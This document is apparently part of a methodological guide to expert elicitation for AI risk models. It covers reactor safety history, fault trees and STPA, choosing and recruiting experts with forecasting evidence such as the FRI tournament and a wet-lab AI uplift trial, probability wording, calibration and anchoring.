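In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, the control panel indicated that it was closed, and the operators shut down pumps that they needed. The study had identified small leaks as a possible start of core damage and had predicted that the containment building would confine the damage, but it hadn't identified a sequence in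 which operators turn off the pumps because they misread an instrument. It had also analysed a different reactor design, so Bartel cautions against comparing the sequences directly.

The accident came after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the USA. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found this consistent with the probability that the study, whose report number was WASH-1400, gave for a release of that kind. This is weak support for the study's estimate, because one accident in 400 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 70 to 1 in 16,000 per reactor-year.

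Later work supported the study's central estimates more than its error bounds. Science Applications, Inc. judged in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, the Electric Power Research Institute, which the nuclear industry funds, conceded that the bounds were perhaps understated but disputed the word "greatly". A 1990 NRC study of five plants, which had 15 more years of data, got similar results but found the plants somewhat safer than Rasmussen's team had thought.

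Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis group, said four decades later that the study had missed no important accident sequence. That seems generous, because the study dealt mainly with faults inside a plant running at full power. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the emergency power and three cores melted.

Rasmussen's team had failure records for at least some reactor parts. An AI workshop has far fewer, so readers should be suspicious if its error bounds are as narrow as those in the Reactor Safety Study. For cases with poor data, Lewis and colleagues recommended using trees to map the sequences of events, stating the limits of knowledge, and giving at most an upper or lower bound.

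### Diagrams for safeguards and control

A panel that mainly wants to discuss safeguards may find a *bow-tie diagram* easier to use. The organisers put one event in the middle, such as "attackers control the hospital's network". Its causes branch to the left, like a fault tree, and its consequences to the right, like an event tree. The organisers then mark the barriers on each path, such as two-step login on the left and offline backups on the right. Missing barriers are easy to spot, but the simple version can't show a single fault that disables several barriers at once.

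Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses a different model of how accidents happen. Analysts draw the loops in which a controller gives commands and receives feedback, and ask how each command could cause harm. A command might be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or stopped too soon. At Three Mile Island, feedback from the panel wrongly indicated that an open valve was closed, so the operators had no reason to close it.

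This makes STPA a good starting point for loss-of-control scenarios. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant is allowed to delete old backups, and a supervisor can cancel a deletion within an hour. If notice of the deletion takes two hours to reach the supervisor, the hospital can lose its backups even though the assistant, the supervisor and the notice all work as designed. A team that draws a fault tree by listing broken parts could easily miss this. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so a workshop that needs them would then have to turn its findings into a tree or a network. Touzet and colleagues propose adapting all of these techniques to AI, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which technique suits which kind of risk.

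### How finely to divide a scenario

AI risk modellers disagree about how many steps to use. One formula from Wisakanto and colleagues has just three factors: the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate each step in a sequence, partly because this shows the bottlenecks where a safeguard would do the most good.

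Narrow questions are easier to answer and to check against evidence. A penetration tester may know how often stolen passwords work but not how often an entire ransomware campaign succeeds. Narrow questions also show where experts disagree. If two experts' estimates for the whole attack differ tenfold, asking about each step may show that they agree on four steps and differ only on the fifth, so the workshop can focus its discussion there.

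The main objection to breaking a scenario into steps is that errors multiply. Suppose an expert who estimates the risk of an attack in one go is typically off by a factor of 4, but is off by a factor of only 1.5 on each of five steps. If the five errors are independent, some will cancel, and the product will typically be off by a factor of about 2.5, which is better than 4. If they are all in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of 7.6. Errors about AI probably tend to be in the same direction, since someone who overrates a model's hacking skills is likely to overrate them at every step.

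Experts may also picture different situations when estimating the same step. When asked how often attackers inside a network can reach the backups, one expert may assume the attackers have a receptionist's password and answer 10%, while another assumes they have an administrator's password and answers 80%. The two experts have assumed different outcomes for the previous step, and averaging their answers would hide this. The organisers can prevent this mismatch by stating exactly what the attackers control at the start of each step.

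Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, which can give a false sense of accuracy. General Electric's experience supports this doubt. In 1953 the company began trying to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster by building up from small malfunctions, and in 1964 its staff admitted that they had failed. They had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and the statisticians and reactor engineers didn't know each other's fields.

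Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested decomposition directly by asking one group to estimate a whole quantity and another to estimate its parts, then comparing both with the true value. The results are mixed. Splitting a question tended to help when people knew little about the total, but did little good or some harm when they already had a fair idea of it. That is mildly encouraging for AI risk, where hardly anyone has a good feel for the total. But these studies used facts that the researchers could look up, whereas nobody can check estimates of catastrophes that haven't happened. Such factual questions also don't test whether people can handle a long chain of dependent events.

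A reasonable rule is to split a step only if the experts have better evidence about its parts than about the whole. Organisers can also have the panel estimate a three-step version of the scenario before a detailed one. If the two probability estimates are 20% and 2%, either the detailed version leaves out a shared cause or the short one leaves out a real obstacle, and the panel should find out which before it reports a number.

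## Choosing the experts

The questions in a single risk model usually come from several fields. The hospital scenario, for example, needs people who know network security and people who know what the newest AI models can do. Neither group is likely to have much practice at estimating the probability of future events. *Superforecasters* have that practice. They are generalists with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a couple of years, but they may know nothing about hospital networks.

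Organisers can pick domain specialists, AI specialists, superforecasters or a mixture. For most workshop questions, nobody will find out which group was right. One exception is a biology question that a laboratory trial answered in 2025.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether AI helps beginners with the hands-on laboratory ("wet-lab") work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without instruction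 for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%).

Before the trial's results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies forecasting, asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues give the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table also includes the success rates that the trial's organisers assumed when calculating how many participants they needed.

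| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups | |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial organisers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

A 27% success rate would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group instead of four. The superforecasters came closest, and the virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were furthest off.

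The ranking of the groups is less certain than the overall error. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences are "somewhat noisy" because the groups were small. None of their four statistical tests between groups reached the usual 5% significance level. The closest result was the virologists' higher forecast for the AI group (p = 0.065). When they repeatedly resampled their data, the three groups stayed in the same order more than 75% of the time. They draw no definite conclusion about forecasting skill and domain knowledge from a single study, which seems right.

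The virologists' forecasts also look better when judged by the ratio of success with AI to success without it. A risk model needs this uplift as well as the baseline, and judging by the medians, the virologists expected AI to increase success by a factor of only 1.3. Their big mistake was about how many beginners would succeed without AI. The trial can't show whose ratio was most accurate, because only nine people completed the core tasks and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated a factor of about 1.4 for a typical task, again with a wide interval. An organiser who dropped the virologists because of their poor forecasts might therefore have lost the best estimates of uplift.

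Virologists mostly work with trained colleagues, so they may not know how beginners fare on their own. The trial's organisers had consulted experts and run pilots but still expected the core tasks to be easier than they were. They also expected growing cells to be harder than it was, because it takes skills people normally learn from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet-only group managed it. A panel estimating a baseline like this one could include some people who teach beginners.

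Choosing the most accurate forecasters would have made little difference to the estimate of overall risk. Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, had a median of 0.18%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

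### Underrating the model and overrating its help

An earlier panel made the opposite mistake and expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests knowledge of how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most respondents said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The same panel also estimated how such capabilities would change the risk of an epidemic.

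So experts underestimated how well the model would do on the test and overestimated how well people would do when using it in a laboratory. Both errors are possible because a model's high test score does not ensure that a beginner using it will succeed. The test's questions come from experts and use technical language. Hong and colleagues suggest that a trained scientist can spot a wrong answer and ask a good follow-up question, while a beginner may be unable to do either. In the trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

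A virologist who hears that a model has beaten her colleagues on a test may picture what she could do with it, and so overestimate what a student could do. The experts probably underestimated the model for a simpler reason. FRI recruited them from leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks and similar places, where few people need to follow AI test scores. That can't be the whole explanation, since the superforecasters also expected models to reach this milestone much later than they did.

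The two errors can cancel out and go unnoticed. Suppose a panel gives a 20% chance that next year's model will match the best virologists, and expects such a model to double beginners' success rate and a weaker one to have no effect. The panel's expected increase is then 20%. If the model will in fact match the virologists but raise success by only 20%, the forecast is exactly right. When a test shows that the model matches the virologists, the panel corrects its first error but has no reason to notice the second, so its forecast rises to a 100% increase, five times the true figure. Organisers who use a benchmark as a key risk indicator run this risk, and they can reduce it by asking AI specialists to forecast the score and people who have watched beginners work to estimate how much a model with that score would help them.

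The trial may understate what AI can do for a determined user. A co-author writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that the trial measured a model's ability combined with the participants' skill in using it. People may take months to learn to use a model well or build tools around it, the co-author adds. The models in the trial are also well over a year old. Once the forecasters knew the result, their median prediction for a repeat of the trial in 2026 was a 7% success rate with AI, and half of their answers fell between 6% and 7.5%. That range is very narrow for a group that had just been so wrong, and it leaves little room for better models to raise the success rate.

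### The 2022 tournament

Experts and superforecasters differ more over the distant future. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and of human extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the medians for the period up to 2100:

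| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

A regulator choosing between 6% and 1% would want to know which group predicts better. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On these, its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

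The notable difference between the groups was in their forecasts about AI. Both underestimated its progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. On four questions about AI's results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

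This may not be a reason to prefer specialists for questions about AI progress, because experts may tend to expect faster progress in their own field, which helps when progress is fast. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Four AI questions are too few to rule out this explanation, especially since most of the results reflect a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected.

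Participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-range risk, so the scores are no guide to who is right about extinction.

### Analysts with access to secrets

The evidence for superforecasters is weaker than enthusiasts often claim. They say that superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read classified information. This would be a strong argument for filling risk panels with generalists if it were true.

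From 2010, the US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market. Staff traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, and a contract's price served as a forecast. The market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts. Over the same period, the agencies funded a tournament for outside teams. The Good Judgment Project won by asking volunteers directly for probabilities and combining their answers with an algorithm.

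On 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, report this figure but say the comparison was not like for like. The project's method drew on ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. The analysts' market forecasts had none of these adjustments.

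Much of the gap may therefore come from how the forecasts were combined. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022) found that when the outside forecasters traded in their own market, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of their forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. The following year, a market of only superforecasters did about as well as the project's best algorithm, which is indirect evidence that selecting people for their record helps. Nobody has directly compared superforecasters with the analysts' market.

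It's also unclear how many of the analysts were experts on the questions they answered. They chose which questions to answer, and a commenter on the review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been predicting the price of the rouble for fun. The differences were small in the fairer comparisons that technicalities and Yagudin found. Health professionals and forecasters performed similarly in the study the pair considered best, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3% in one unpublished comparison of two crowds.

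The intelligence agencies hardly used their market, and its funding ended in 2020. One of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited it. The interviewees mostly blamed office politics and decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities. Samotin and colleagues note that analysts who have built careers on their expertise may resist a system that gives their opinion no extra weight. A regulator might react the same way to a panel without recognised specialists, so including some makes sense even if superforecasters are equally accurate.

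AI models are becoming another option. In July 2026, FRI reported that they had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuously updated forecasting test. Dominus (2026) disputes part of this, because forecasters receive the current market price for some questions, and by August no forecaster had beaten that price by more than luck could explain. A risk workshop has no market price to start from. Its organizers would also have to decide whether an AI company's model should help judge the risks of that company's products.

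### How many people to ask

Averaging more answers reduces the error, but only the part that the experts don't share. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of *n* answers has an error variance of:

**σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)**

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the typical error of five experts' average is 66% of a single expert's. It falls to 61% with ten experts and 58% with 20, but adding more can't bring it below about 55%. If the organisers instead invite five virologists and five AI specialists, and the two groups' errors are unrelated, the typical error of the ten experts' average is 47%. In practice the groups will share some errors, as the missed virology forecast shows, but after the first handful of virologists, a different kind of expert is likely to add more than another virologist.

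Small panels are also sensitive to a single unusual member. For *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995), Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists and asked each to give probability distributions for several quantities, including how much the world would warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Most of the warming estimates overlapped heavily, but one scientist gave a far lower figure than the rest and was very sure of it.

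Suppose 15 scientists estimate 3°C and one estimates 0.3°C. The average of all 16 estimates is 2.8°C. If the organisers had picked four of the scientists at random, they would have had a one-in-four chance of including the dissenter, and the average would have been 2.3°C. Otherwise, the average would have been 3°C and the organisers would not have learned that anyone disagreed.

Deliberately excluding dissenters would defeat much of the purpose of consulting experts. Millner, Calel and colleagues note in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty?* that interviews of this kind let scientists account for known flaws in climate models, which the models' own results can't do. But one dissenter among 16 experts doesn't mean the dissenting view has a one-in-sixteen chance of being right, because the proportion depends on whom the organisers invited. Organisers should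 therefore publish each person's answers, anonymously if necessary, alongside any average.

### Who accepts the invitation

The experts in the 2022 tournament were not a representative sample of their fields. Bridget Williams, who wrote up its results on biological risk with FRI, says the organisers advertised for experts and approached university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers thought their biological-risk experts were probably more worried about catastrophes than, for example, people at a global health security conference.

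Some of this bias can arise even if the organisers invite everyone. For example, a field might have 1,000 experts, of whom 200 are very worried about AI. If 40% of the worried experts accept and only 10% of the others do, the panel has 80 of each. Half of the panel is very worried, compared with a fifth of the field, and a larger panel recruited the same way would be just as skewed.

People who drop out can skew a panel further. In the tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, who were used to this kind of work. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and gradually losing motivation. The number of biological-risk experts, more than half of whom were graduate students, fell from 14 to seven. The seven who remained gave a final median estimate of 1.01% for human extinction from a pathogen by 2100, more than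 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%. Williams looked only at people who had completed both the first and last surveys and found that dropouts didn't explain the changes between them.

Before inviting anyone, organisers can write down what counts as expertise, list the people who qualify and set a number of places for each field and type of employer. If someone refuses, they can then invite a similar person instead of whoever is keenest. To find out how much refusals matter, they can ask those who decline one or two of the main questions, which takes five minutes. If these answers are much lower than the panel's, the panel's estimate is probably too high for the field as a whole. The final report should state how many people the organisers invited and how many refused or dropped out.

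Experts also need a way to skip individual questions. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, participants complained that they could choose "very low confidence" but not "out of my expertise". Without that option, a virologist's guess about malware would count as much as a security researcher's estimate in a mixed panel.

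### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about an unreleased AI model usually work for the company that built it, and may own shares in it. Independent researchers can have interests too. For example, a biosecurity institute may find it easier to raise money when the risk looks high. *Structured expert judgment* (2015) warns that any expert's view will suit some interested parties and harm others, so a decision-maker who relies on one expert invites accusations of bias.

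Asking experts whether they are impartial won't help much. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* points out that people generally think their own judgement is less biased than that of people who disagree with them. Organisers will learn more from facts they can check, such as employers, shareholdings, research funding and public positions on regulation.

Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would leave few people who understand the newest models. It is better for company staff to present evidence and answer the panel's questions, but not give estimates that count towards the result. If the organisers also need estimates from company staff, they can calculate the result with and without them. If including them lowers the estimated risk from 2% to 1.8%, the difference is not a concern, but a drop to 0.2% means that the result depends heavily on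 the choice of experts.

The organisers can have interests of their own, particularly if they built the risk model or hope for another contract. *Critical Orientation in the Jungle of Currently Available Methods*, a guide to tracing the sources of food poisoning, describes one safeguard, in which an independent steering group prepares the questions but doesn't answer them. The laboratory trial also limited its funders' influence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, each had a representative on the advisory board and commented on the design, but neither had authority over it.

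## Wording the questions and limiting anchoring

Organisers need questions that every panel member reads the same way and answers that fit into the risk model. Words such as "likely" make poor answers, because people can agree on a word but have very different probabilities in mind.

### Words of likelihood

In March 1951 the CIA office that wrote the US government's main intelligence forecasts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the office's senior members, what odds this meant. As Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in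 mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. This was the group's 29th such estimate, and Kent wondered whether they had spent five months agreeing on sentences without agreeing on what they meant.

Kent and a colleague tried to give the words fixed meanings. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but saw that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and used only five grades, from "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5) to "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6). Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that he was giving language a bogus precision. Kent wasn't entirely consistent. His chart puts "probably not" at about 30%, with "unlikely" as a synonym, but his note to readers puts "unlikely" at about 25%. A CIA survey described in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general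 agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on most other terms.

Official scales now match verbal terms to probability ranges. US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), and climate scientists use the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The IPCC has a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%.

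| ICD 203 term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

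An event with a 15% probability is "very unlikely" on the American scale but "unlikely" on the IPCC's. Climate scientists and former intelligence analysts on the same panel could therefore describe the same risk in different words. The American scale also stops at 1%, so it has no words to distinguish a risk of 1 in 200 from one of 1 in 2 million.

Readers may not use a published scale when they interpret probability terms. David Budescu and his colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. People generally gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, the answers moved closer to the intended meaning, and people distinguished better between the terms.

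Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with the American scale and 924 participants. On average, 32% of interpretations matched the official meaning when participants saw no numbers, compared with 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the term. Participants who had to click a link or hover over the term to see the range did little better than those who had no numbers. In a third experiment, with 1,202 participants, Mandel and Irwin (2023), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found that numbers conveyed probabilities better than words, and that adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit.

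People who prefer words to numbers still have a point, since an expert with only a vague idea of a probability may feel silly writing "37%". But the expert can express that vagueness with a wide range, which the organisers can carry through the risk model, unlike a phrase such as "may well".

### Scoring the forecasts

Numbers also make it possible to check how good a group's forecasts are. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated analyst gives each of many events a 75% chance, about three-quarters of them will happen.

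Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit that covers the Middle East and Africa. Fifteen analysts made the forecasts between March 2005 and December 2011, choosing from nine probabilities between 0/10 and 10/10. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. The stated probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points, a smaller gap than that of the political experts in a well-known earlier study.

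The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and officials. Members of an anonymous risk panel don't face that pressure, so they may not make the same error.

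Mandel and Barnes then tried correcting the forecasts by making them more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%. This cut the typical error to about 5 percentage points, although they chose the correction using the same forecasts on which they tested it. They advise other organisations not to copy it without first studying their own forecasting record. A risk panel would have particular reason to be careful, because the same rule would change a 10% chance of catastrophe to 0%.

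A larger follow-up gives some support to the poets. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, started with 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them, which analysts had expressed in words. After translation into numbers, these forecasts were also well calibrated and underconfident. Words can evidently convey useful information when somebody knows how to translate them, but Kent's colleagues had no code for doing so.

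Both studies depended on someone being able to tell whether the event had happened. In the 2014 study, about 20% of the forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event sharply enough. One forecast was that distrust would prevent a relationship from becoming "a stronger alliance", but readers could easily disagree about whether an exchange of military advisers counted as one. Organisers can catch such problems by having an expert who won't be answering the questions help write them, as Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) recommend in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*.

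The Canadian results are of little use for judging forecasts of rare catastrophes, because the lowest probability above zero that an analyst could choose was 10%. They don't show whether the analysts could tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

### How a number pulls on later estimates

A precise question can still distort the answer if it contains a number. *Anchoring* occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their later estimate towards it. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then what the percentage was. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. In a 2014 project, 36 research groups repeated several anchoring experiments and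 found larger effects than the original ones.

Expertise gives only limited protection against anchoring. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents inspect a house and estimate its value. All the agents received the same information, apart from the asking price. Their valuations moved by about 41% of the difference between the highest and lowest asking prices, compared with 48% for business students. The agents mostly denied that the asking price had influenced them.

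A *stated baseline* is probably the most important anchor in a risk workshop. Like an asking price, it contains some information. Suppose the organisers say that 5% of attacks on hospitals succeed without AI. An expert who would otherwise have answered 12% for attacks with AI may start from 5% and adjust upwards too little. If the pull were as strong as it was for the estate agents, she would answer about 9%, and her estimate of the uplift would fall from seven percentage points to four. Experts should take the 5% into account if it comes from good records, but if the organisers guessed it, their guess will influence the estimates with AI as well as the baseline.

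The order of tasks can have a similar effect. Organisers may ask how much damage attackers could do with a model that solves an easy benchmark task, then with one that solves a harder task, and so on. The first answer anchors the second, and experts may feel they should raise their estimate a little each time. Participants in a 2025 workshop on malware reported an upward drift in their estimates.

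Worked examples can also anchor experts' answers. If the instructions show a completed form with an answer of 20%, experts may treat 20% as typical. Organisers could reduce this risk by using an example on an unrelated topic, such as next month's rainfall in Lisbon, and showing two versions with very different numbers.

People even infer what is normal from the answer scale. In a German survey from 1985, 16% of people said they watched more than two and a half hours of television a day when that was the highest option. When the lowest option covered everything up to two and a half hours, 38% reported watching more. A risk panel that sees "more than 10%" as the top option may likewise conclude that 10% is a high estimate. Asking people to type a number into an empty box avoids this, but those who have no idea often write 50%. In a Dutch survey about health risks, people who marked their answer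 on a line gave 0%, 50% and 100% less often than people who wrote a number.

The last common anchor is a colleague's first answer. Organisers can keep it out of the first round by collecting everyone's estimates before anyone speaks. In later rounds they want the experts to learn from one another, so removing this anchor would also remove useful information.

### One in fifteen million

The largest known effect of question format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) work on human extinction. Alongside its 2022 tournament, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate was a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The 5% estimate fell between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%.

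FRI then gave the same group a different form. It listed ten known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn baby becoming US president. People filled in the blank in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The estimates had fallen by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, respectively.

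FRI changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but the examples clearly mattered. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, said in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that when his team removed the lowest example, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have meant "very unlikely" and picked a number that seemed to express it. Percentages can also mislead in the other direction. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and put the probability at perhaps 15%.

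Neither set of answers is very reliable. At the time of the interview, FRI hadn't tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. Both groups would probably be less affected, because most had thought about these risks before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But the two groups' medians for extinction differed by only a factor of six, so if the form changed experts' answers by even a factor of ten, the effect would be larger than the disagreement the tournament was meant to investigate.

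Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) write in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people tend to ignore a very unlikely event until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight. This matters for policy because some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a regulator should treat an estimate of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%.

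Researchers can test formats on rare events whose frequency they know, such as deaths from bee stings. Karger said in 2024 that early results from a few hundred people suggested some formats produce more accurate answers. In three other experiments, people gave very different estimates for the same hazards depending on whether they answered as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", and showing them other risks for comparison didn't reduce the difference.

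The format also affects how readers interpret the results. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) note that people see "1 in 200" as more likely than "5 in 1,000", although the two are equal. This may partly explain FRI's result, since someone who finds "1 in 200" alarming will need a much larger X to express a slight risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some people will think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Using one denominator throughout, such as "out of 100,000", is safer.

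Where possible, organisers should break a scenario into steps so that experts don't have to estimate tiny probabilities. For example, three conditional probabilities of 5% multiply to 1 in 8,000. If organisers can't avoid asking about a tiny probability, they could first ask for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down, as Stan Pinsent suggested in a comment on FRI's plans. They could also ask each expert the same question in two formats. An expert who answers 0.5% in one format and 1 in 20,000 in the other, a hundredfold difference, should see both answers before choosing.

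### The four-step question

For most other quantities, organisers can ask for a range as well as a single number. People usually make their ranges too narrow. If they start from a best guess and move outwards, the guess anchors them and they stop too soon. In the *four-step question*, experts therefore give the two ends of the range first. They also state how confident they are in the range, instead of having to produce one that matches a set confidence level, such as 90%.

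A version for the hospital scenario might read:

> Suppose criminal groups with unrestricted use of this model made thousands of such attempts during 2027. Out of every 100 attempts, how many would leave the hospital without its records for more than 24 hours?

| Step | Question | One expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Realistically, what is the lowest the number could be? | 5 |
| 2 | Realistically, what is the highest it could be? | 20 |
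| 3 | What is your best guess? | 8 |
| 4 | How confident are you that the true number is between your lowest and highest? | 60% |

Asking about "thousands of such attempts" largely removes the effect of chance from the answer, so the range from 5 to 20 reflects the expert's uncertainty about the success rate.

Another expert might give a range with 90% confidence, so the organisers have to convert the ranges to a common level before comparing them. A simple method is to stretch or shrink each side in proportion. For a best guess *B*, lowest value *L*, highest value *H*, stated confidence *C* and a common level of 80%:

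**new lowest = B − (B − L) × 80% / C**

**new highest = B + (H − B) × 80% / C**

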